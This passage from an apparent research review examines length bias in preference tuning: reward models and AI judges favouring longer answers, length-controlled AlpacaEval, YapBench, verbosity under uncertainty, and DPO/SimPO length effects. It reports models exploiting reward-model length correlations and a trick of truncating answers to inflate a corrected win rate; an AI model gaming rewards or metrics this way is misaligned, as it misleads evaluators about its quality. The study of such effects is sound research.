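In their most striking experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the learned reward model and rewarded the chat model only for approaching a target length L:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

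The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Another comparison method kept the longest of eight answers from the untuned model. AI judges then compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the untuned model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each method's average answer length in tokens and the share of comparisons it won.

| Preferences | PPO with the learned reward | PPO with the length-only reward | Longest of eight untuned answers |
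|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 230 tokens, 58% | 118 tokens, 56% | 141 tokens, 48% |
| Stack | 257 tokens, 58% | 252 tokens, 59% | 249 tokens, 57% |
| RLCD | 94 tokens, 63% | 98 tokens, 64% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about two points. Within that margin, the learned reward, which was meant to capture what people value in an answer, performed the same as a reward based only on length.

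On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56% of its comparisons with answers only 18 tokens longer than the untuned model's. Choosing the longest of eight untuned answers produced even longer answers, but they won only 48%. Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides the number of tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. It discourages repetition and other strange text, so the model may have learned to reach the target length by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-only model's answers were longer, but its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The longest of eight samples is an imperfect comparison, however, since an answer may be the longest because the model drifted off topic.

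### Changing the algorithm and the data

Singhal and colleagues tried both changing the reward model and adjusting PPO. If the reward model causes responses to grow longer, the first approach should affect length more reliably than the second.

"A Long Way to Go" tested four changes to PPO: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, subtracting points for length and ignoring answers above a certain length. On WebGPT, three of the four worked, reducing the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The best of them, rescaling the rewards, won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. The AI judges therefore rated answers about 100 tokens shorter almost as highly, which is good evidence that most of the removed tokens were superfluous.

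The changes worked less well elsewhere. On Stack, answers stayed at around 250 tokens. On RLCD, they ranged from 72 to 97 tokens and won only 41% to 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. In every run, answers remained longer than before tuning and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. When the researchers penalised length directly, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack. If the model could easily have increased its reward in other ways, it should have done so once length no longer helped.

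The researchers then changed the preference data. To balance it by length, they removed pairs until preferred answers that were, say, 20 tokens longer than the rejected ones were as common as those 20 tokens shorter. To teach relevance, they also tried adding pairs in which an answer to the right question, even one that a labeller had rejected, was preferred to an answer to a different question. The table gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and answer length.

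| Preferences | Original data | Balanced by length | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but without length to rely on, the reward model did barely better than chance. Part of the drop may be less worrying than it looks, because balancing discards training data. Also, if the test pairs kept their original imbalance, a model that ignores length loses an advantage on them.

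On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed even though length no longer predicted the preferred answer in the training data. The reward model may have learned to reward something longer answers usually have, such as detail. A length bias is therefore possible even when the training data doesn't favor longer answers.

The balanced Stack data gave the clearest evidence that the reward makes answers longer. Tuning a chat model on it cut the average answer from 203 tokens to 148, and the tuned model won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO model, which averaged 257. Both runs used the same algorithm and differed only in the preference data. PPO also did not lengthen answers when it used a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. However, DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets, even though it has no separate reward model.

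Shen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They trained two reward networks together, a large one and a small one designed to pick up simple patterns such as length, and then discarded the small one. PPO increased the length of one chat model's answers by 34% with an ordinary reward model, but by only 14% with the large network from the pair. Human evaluators preferred the shorter answers in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

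Their results also complicate the link between correlation and length. The reward model with the lowest correlation, 0.18, produced that 34% increase, while the one with the highest, 0.39, produced only a 2% increase. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a weak correlation didn't guarantee a small effect.

### Length bias in AI judges

The win rates in Singhal and colleagues' study came from simulated annotators built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model. If these judges favour long answers, the tuned models' wins partly reflect the same bias the study was investigating. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to their other measurements. The growth in length, the correlations and the comparison of rewards at equal length do not depend on the judges.

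The evidence against these judges is fairly strong. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, first had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written to the same creative prompt, such as a request for a blog post about Hawaii. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. That could have been the right choice, so they turned to conversations for which a person had already recorded a preference. They measured bias with

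$$P(\text{judge disagrees}\mid\text{person chose the shorter})-P(\text{judge disagrees}\mid\text{person chose the longer})$$

GPT-4 was 33 percentage points more likely to contradict a person who had preferred the shorter answer than one who had preferred the longer answer. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 43 points.

This measure exaggerates the difference between judges and people, because people in the dataset also tended to choose longer answers. Suppose a person and a judge each choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, but disagree on 30 pairs, 15 in each direction. The judge then contradicts 15 of the person's 40 choices of a shorter answer, or 37.5%, and 15 of the 60 choices of a longer one, or 25%. The measure gives 0.125 even though both favour length equally. If they still disagreed on 30 pairs, both would have to choose the longer answer more than 70% of the time to produce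 GPT-4's score. A preference that strong seems unlikely in human data, so GPT-4 probably did favour length more than people did.

The effect of this bias on the length-only experiment is less clear. The AI judges did not prefer the longest of eight untuned answers on WebGPT, whereas a judge that only counted words would have. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 preferred the less verbose model to standard PPO in 60% of comparisons, slightly more often than the human evaluators did. The bias appears to raise the scores of long answers without deciding every comparison. The near tie between the learned and length-only rewards may still mean only that both satisfied the same judges, and human evaluators might have found a difference.

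Newer judges vary widely in how much they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. Scores range from −1, if a judge always chose the shorter version, to 1, if it always chose the longer.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
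| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of these scores can be as high as 0.14, so the first two judges may have had no preference. When the short version was incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude could apparently distinguish answers that lacked content from answers that only lacked padding.

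The results of other tests differ more sharply. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the highest verbosity bias among 21 judges on a standard set of questions was 0.010, for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was also one of the four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), where the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons on average, even though the summaries typically differed by only 13 or 14 words.

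The two tests use different tasks and definitions of bias, and *Reliability without Validity* warns against applying its result to other settings. Zarei and colleagues also had no human judgements, so some of the longer summaries may have deserved to win. When they forced the summaries to nearly the same length, the longer one still won 57% of the time, although the typical difference was about one word. A single word is unlikely to sway a judge, so at least this remaining advantage probably comes from something other than length, such as an extra fact.

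### Current reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models favour longer answers when the content stays roughly the same. They had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to make them wordier. One original answer said in ten words that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version took 41 words and used phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training". To cancel out other effects of rewriting, the researchers had each wordy version rewritten in plain language and compared the two rewrites.

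The reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Similar tests covered lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with those of human evaluators, so the reward models tended to favor features that people mildly disliked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these biases in the preference data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. This fits the account that a mild imbalance becomes a strong bias, but the evidence is more direct for lists and jargon than for length. The wordy rewrites also added some information. The one about exercise, for example, added that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes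 a day, which a reader might find useful.

Newer reward models can depend on length much less than those in Singhal and colleagues' study. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a new training set, used a reward model to score five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between score and length was 0.31. The highest-scoring answer was the longest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and preferred answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models err in the other direction and penalise wordiness.

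The original study's numbers shouldn't be applied to current chat models, because its reward models were small, its human preference data was noisy, and the answers it studied were rarely longer than a few paragraphs. But a correlation of 0.31 does not make a reward model safe to optimise against. In Shen and colleagues' study, PPO lengthened the answers by a third even though the correlation was only 0.18.

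## The case that longer answers are often better, and where it fails

Evidence, explanations and warnings all take words, so an answer that includes them will usually be longer than one that doesn't. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together gets more help from a paragraph on doses and warning signs than from the word "usually". On this view, people who choose longer answers mostly do so for the extra information, and a model that learns to write more is learning to be helpful. Researchers count how often people prefer the longer answer as evidence of bias, but these counts can't rule this view out. For example, in the test data used by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, but we can't tell from that figure whether they liked the length or the content.

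### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They propose that the quality of an answer z to a request x has two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

Desirability (D) is the probability that a judge finds the answer acceptable. It covers correctness, consistency and tone, and does not depend on length. Information mass (H) is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Conditional entropy measures H, and it stays the same if someone pastes the same text three times.

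They tested each part on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. GPT-4 served as both. To vary desirability, they told GPT-4 to write biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or rambling answers while keeping the average entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. All five kinds won far fewer than half of their comparisons with the ordinary answers. Pasting an ordinary answer three times also lowered its win rate, so the judge wasn't simply favoring longer answers.

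The researchers varied information mass by asking GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. A third prompt asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People also compared these answers, first with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 363 words, and then with reference answers of similar length.

| Answers requested | Win rate against ordinary answers: people | Win rate against ordinary answers: GPT-4 | Win rate at similar length: people | Win rate at similar length: GPT-4 |
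|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People rejected the concise answers even more often than GPT-4 did, which is good evidence that the preference for detail is not limited to AI judges. When the detailed answers were compared with reference answers of similar length, their win rate fell from 11.6 points above 50% to 6.0 points above, so length accounted for about half of their lead. However, the matching was loose. Hu and colleagues sorted answers into bands 200 words wide, so a 40-word answer could be compared with a 190-word one. This may be why the concise answers still lost about 70% of the time.

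They also applied the matched comparison to Tülu 2, an earlier version of the Allen Institute's open models. DPO had lengthened its answers from roughly 190 words to 275. At similar lengths, the three sizes of the model kept 68%, 79% and 84% of DPO's gain in win rate, so preference tuning can improve more than length. These shares are much higher than the 2% that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT, though that figure came from the reward model's own scores instead of an AI judge's choices.

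The experiments are more convincing than the proposed formula. They show that desirability and information both matter, but not that a judge adds them together. If judges did, enough information could make up for any amount of abuse. Entropy also measures information regardless of whether the reader wants it. The rambling answers contained about as much information as the ordinary ones, so Hu and colleagues have to count their irrelevance as low desirability. Deciding whether extra detail improves an answer therefore still requires a separate judgement of relevance.

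In one of their own examples, a user asked whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose an answer of more than 500 words about context and nuance, while people preferred the shorter reference. The long answer contained more information, but the user had asked for a decision about one tweet.

The benefit of extra words also seems to shrink as an answer gets longer. Ten reward models gave Hu and colleagues' concise answers an average score of 1.2, their ordinary answers 3.2 and their detailed answers 4.1. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of reward against length, which rose steeply for short answers, flattened for long ones and in some cases turned slightly downwards.

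### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

Developers who use AlpacaEval to choose between models need to know how much of a win rate comes from length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the original score was easy to manipulate. Asking GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model, for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

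Their correction uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect the chance of an outcome. For a model m and a reference model b answering request x, the log-odds that the judge prefers m are

$$\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}$$

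Δlen is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so each additional paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term accounts for how hard each request is for the reference model. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

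Suppose the fitted model term is −0.4, φ is 1, and the request term is zero. On a request where m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The log-odds are then 0.36, and m has a 59% chance of winning. With the length term removed, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so m now looks worse than the reference. Doubling the length difference would have raised the original chance only to 64%.

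The correction had large effects on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (reference) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

It also greatly reduced the effect of prompting for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo now scored 41.9% when prompted to be concise and 51.6% when prompted to be detailed. The remaining drop for concise answers suggests that they were worse in some way other than length.

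Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected scores against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. With the correction, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters could also favor longer answers, but if they had done so as strongly as the AI judge, the correction should have lowered the correlation. The increase therefore suggests that the judge favored length more strongly than the voters did. With only 38 models in the comparison, though, the evidence that the correlation really increased is modest (p = 0.07).

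Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression can include other features, such as lists. Chatbot Arena adopted this idea in 2024 under the name style control. Its ratings already used the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength β for each chat model instead of a score for each answer. Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k s_k$$

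Each s_k is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headings, lists or bold text. The weights γ_k are the same for all models, so ranking the models by their strengths β compares them as if every pair of answers had the same style. This method differs from AlpacaEval's mainly in that people cast the votes, so the weights describe the voters' average taste instead of an AI judge's.

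Both regressions assume that any credit a model earns through length or style is undeserved. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, a way for a model to influence the judge without giving a better answer. But if a model writes more on requests where it has more to say, the regression attributes some of the benefit of the added content to length. The AlpacaEval formula also uses one length effect per model for all requests, so it treats extra words as equally valuable in an essay and a unit conversion.

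The correction can be exploited too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the best ones intact, which made its losses look like a result of short length. The regression then raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Discouraging large length effects when fitting the regression reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

Hu and colleagues object that length-controlled scores disagree with human preferences. The regression gave the concise answers a score of 35.2%, while people preferred them only 10.8% of the time. This is not quite a fair comparison, because the regression estimates the result if the answers were equally long, while people compared answers of different lengths. Hu and colleagues' own method compares answers of similar length, but it requires a reference answer for every length band. They had GPT-4 write these references to specified word counts,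 which may have led it to pad them. When a long-winded answer is compared with a padded reference, the padding may not count against either.

So these methods can help decide which of two models writes better at a given length, but not whether either answer should have been that long. The right length is easiest to judge when a request clearly calls for only a few words.

### Requests that need only a few words

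*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts, each with the shortest answer that would satisfy a typical user. The set includes 126 factual questions, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 requests for a single line of code. The other 60 prompts are empty, meaningless or too vague to act on, such as "42" or "help", and call for a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification.

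If a model's answer has L characters and the minimal answer has B, the score for that prompt is

$$\text{excess}=\max(0,\,L-B)$$

Borisov and colleagues take the median excess in each of the three categories and average the medians. They tested 76 models and settings, counting only the visible answer and ignoring formatting symbols.

| Model | Vague or empty prompts | Factual questions | One-line code | Average |
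|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered only "Jupiter", while three newer models added diameters, comparisons and lists. DeepSeek V3.2, when asked who discovered penicillin, gave a history from Fleming's holiday to the Nobel Prize. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the prompt "42" by covering molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Spider-Man.

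The argument for long answers doesn't work when a user asks who wrote *1984*. The user may enjoy learning more about Orwell but doesn't need to. Because the extra facts are mostly correct, a judge that rewards information could easily prefer the longer answer.

Models that can solve hard problems can also give a one-word answer like "Jupiter", so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the extra length. GPT-5 was close to the minimum on factual questions but wrote 273 extra characters on vague prompts, and Grok 4 was almost perfectly brief with code but not with facts. Versions of the same model can also differ greatly. The GLM series went from an average excess of 1,427 characters in version 4.5 to 931 in version 4.6 and 66 in version 4.7. Switching reasoning on made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Writing one token at a time can't explain the sixtyfold range among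 models either, because they all write that way.

Borisov and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to habits learned in post-training. This is the most plausible explanation, though they did not compare any model before and after tuning, and successive versions may differ in other ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo's brevity suggests that preference tuning does not always produce long answers, because OpenAI had used RLHF on the GPT-3.5 chat models too.

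Newer models tended to write slightly more. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so date accounted for about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, 57 independent models would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. Models from the same company are not independent, which makes the evidence weaker still. The published results cover models up to the end of 2025, so they don't show whether the trend continued in 2026.

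GPT-5.2's median excess of 50 characters on factual questions is about what a model would add by answering in complete sentences. For example, the sentence "Mercury is the smallest planet in our solar system." is 44 characters longer than the one-word answer "Mercury".

About nine tenths of the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 comes from the vague prompts, where it is most debatable what the minimal answer should be. When prompted with "42", GPT-5.2 mentioned *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and asked the user for context if they had meant something else. Some users would prefer that to a bare request for clarification. Borisov and colleagues acknowledge that the right length has no universal standard, and they revised or removed prompts that their reviewers kept disagreeing about.

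YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct. It treats its questions as too easy for this to matter, but a model that replied "No" to everything would get an almost perfect score. Every test is a single message, so a model gets no credit for details that would save the user a second question, and it can't learn that the user likes short replies. YapBench also runs the models through a programming interface without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat product normally adds, so the same model may give longer or shorter answers in its own app.

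### Saying more when unsure

Extra text can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee, who gave models mathematics questions that already contained the answers. Models tuned with RLHF still wrote long, unnecessary calculations and sometimes made mistakes in them.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied a related behavior they call verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk around a question when they don't know the answer. They asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long and told them to be as concise as possible, using a single phrase if they could. They counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

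Every model gave verbose answers on every dataset. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in about 14% of cases. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 15% on exam questions to 50% on questions about books and film scripts. Some answers repeated the question or added details. Others were evasive, such as "It is very large" for the size of a dataset, when the correct answer was 3,029. When asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit". The correct answer was bunny costumes.

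Zhang and colleagues scored each response by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. The table shows the averages for all 14 models.

| Questions | Recall, concise answers | Recall, verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Qasper) | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Several documents at once (LongBench) | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) | 39.0% | 29.7% |
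| One relevant document among 30 (NQ30) | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.8% | 53.1% |

Recall favours long answers, because each additional word is another chance to match the correct answer, so the true gap between concise and verbose answers is probably larger. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku on LongBench, where verbose answers scored 9 points higher than concise ones. The gap did not reliably shrink in more capable models.

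Zhang and colleagues also found that four models were less certain when they wrote more. For the three open models, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words low probability. For the closed model, they measured how much its answers varied when they repeated a question.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on the first token. If the answer is 16.5 and the model is confident, "16" is clearly the most probable start. If the model is unsure, the probability is spread over many options, and a safe choice, such as the word "average" from the question, may be the most probable. An answer can't end there, so the model has to keep writing. This would directly link uncertainty to length, but the researchers base it on inspecting individual responses and did not test it by intervening.

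The comparison doesn't show that verbosity causes mistakes, since a hard question could make a model both wordier and less accurate. But questions that are hard for every model can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues passed a question to a second, stronger model whenever the first gave a verbose answer, which would hardly help if the same questions made both models wordy. The share of verbose answers fell from 29% for GPT-4o alone to 16% when Mistral 7B answered first. It fell from 26% to 11% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the second model, and from 18% to 12% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. So a model's wordiness depends partly on what that model finds difficult.

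This complicates the argument that answers deserve credit for the information they contain. A list of three guesses contains more information than one guess and is more likely to include the right answer, but the reader can't tell which guess to believe. An evaluation based on recall would reward the list, and so might a reward model that gives higher scores to thorough answers. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so their results don't show whether tuning created this tendency or failed to remove it.

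### What developers specify

Developers treat response length as something to control. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* includes response length, along with tone and personality, among the behaviours OpenAI wants to shape, and explains that models learn these from data instead of being explicitly programmed. One default in the first version, as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits".

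That rule reflects both sides of the argument, but it doesn't specify how much thoroughness is worth a given amount of the reader's time. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also aims to give users as much freedom to customise the assistant as is safe and practical, which suggests that they should be able to choose longer or shorter answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* removed outdated guidance for models from before the reasoning era.

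A written rule is also only a target, since it affects answers only if training gets the model to follow it. OpenAI therefore needs to test how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents a set of these tests.

OpenAI's help page for developers on controlling response length gives cost, speed and relevance as reasons to do so. It recommends output token limits, reasoning and verbosity settings, clear instructions, examples, and stop sequences (strings that end the response when the model writes them). Token limits and stop sequences only cut the text off. The verbosity setting, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, guides the model to write a shorter or longer answer and can be low, medium or high.

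Asking for brevity also helps, but only partly. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin et al. (2026) tested prompts that provoke excessively long output and found that a fixed reminder to be concise shortened the longest responses for several kinds of prompt. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the responses were longer than necessary even though every prompt asked for the shortest possible answer.

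## Whether the training algorithm itself changes length

A tuning algorithm with its own bias toward length could make models wordier even if people preferred longer answers only when the extra length improved them and the reward model reproduced their judgements perfectly. Researchers suspect that DPO and GRPO have such a bias because of how their formulas add up or average over an answer's tokens.

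### DPO's implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the best possible model under the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

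where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term acts as an implicit reward. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so this reward is a sum over them:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

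Training then raises the implicit reward of each preferred answer above that of the rejected one, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose β is 0.1 and tuning has made every token in two answers 2% more likely. An answer of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of about 0.2, and one of 400 tokens has about 0.8. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this 0.6 difference into a 65% preference for the longer answer, although tuning changed each token by the same amount. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this dependence on length makes DPO overestimate the rewards of long preferred answers and underestimate those of short ones, and that the model becomes verbose as a result.

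Which answer leads in the example depends on whether tuning makes the tokens more or less likely. If it had made every token 2% less likely, the shorter answer would lead by the same 0.6. At the start of training neither answer leads, because the tuned model and the reference model are identical and every term in the sum is zero. If the labels were random, the pushes towards and away from long answers would cancel out on average. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF. The sum therefore can't create a preference for length by itself, but it could magnify an existing one or make the model generalise badly from limited data.

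Lu and colleagues tested their claim on UltraFeedback (about 61,000 comparisons). They took 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained Tülu 2 13B on each group. They also tried SamPO, their variant of DPO, which randomly draws the same number of tokens from both answers before adding up the ratios. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, where the model scored 49.7 before tuning.

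| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

In the middle row, both runs used the same data, so the nine-point difference comes from the algorithm. This is good evidence that unequal token counts can reduce accuracy in DPO training, but the evidence that they increase length is much weaker. DPO on all pairs lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 tokens to 372, and SamPO still lengthened them to 339. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) repeated the comparison on other data, and SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, at 421 tokens against 384 for a small Qwen model and 383 against 378 for Llama 3.1 8B. If unequal token counts were the main cause of verbosity, equalising them with SamPO should have made answers shorter than DPO's in both studies.

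### Answers twice as long as the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study DPO's effect on length closely, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The preferred texts were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, yet the tuned models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. On the dialogues, this happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

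Answers were longer when β was smaller. Under the RLHF objective, a small β amplifies even a slight preference with any tuning algorithm, so this part of the increase in length is not specific to DPO.

Park and colleagues propose, as a further cause, that DPO learns a rule that works on its training data but extrapolates badly to unfamiliar text, much as a separate reward model does when PPO optimizes against it. They found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but that length explained between 30% and 46% of the reward's variation on answers the tuned models wrote themselves. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats this poor extrapolation as a structural weakness of DPO-like algorithms.

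Some of that correlation arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. A tuned model tends to pick the tokens that tuning made more likely, so in its own answers the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If that divergence is 0.03 per token and β is 0.1, the implicit reward averages 0.3 for a 100-token answer and 1.2 for a 400-token answer. The reward would rise with length in such samples even if tuning had changed only the model's tone, so the correlation is weak evidence for why the answers doubled in length.

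A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), offers better support for the idea of a shortcut. It compared models of several sizes and found that weaker ones relied much more on length, as did models that could move only a little from the reference model. A model limited in either way seems to learn the simplest feature that fits the data.

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Repeating the derivation gives a loss with one extra term:

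$$-\log\sigma\Big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The plus sign makes the length term account for part of a longer answer's win, so the model learns less from that pair. With α = 0.01 and a length difference of 100 tokens, a pair at the start of training gets a weight of 0.27 in the update if the longer answer won and 0.73 if the shorter one won. Ordinary DPO gives a weight of 0.5 in both cases.

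With this loss, answers stayed much closer to their original length. GPT-4, as judge, rated them slightly better than ordinary DPO's on dialogues and slightly worse on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. That is a good result for much shorter answers, since GPT-4 tends to favour long ones. A stronger KL penalty also shortens answers, so Park and colleagues compared runs whose answers were equally long. The runs with the length term won up to 20% more on dialogues and 15% more on summaries.

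The correction can overshoot. In Ferrara and colleagues' tests, it removed 77% to 89% of the tokens DPO had added, but the tuned models tended to favour the shorter answer when the two answers in a pair differed greatly in length. With a larger α, answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more headings, lists and other Markdown formatting.

### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the reward itself. Their algorithm drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

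$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

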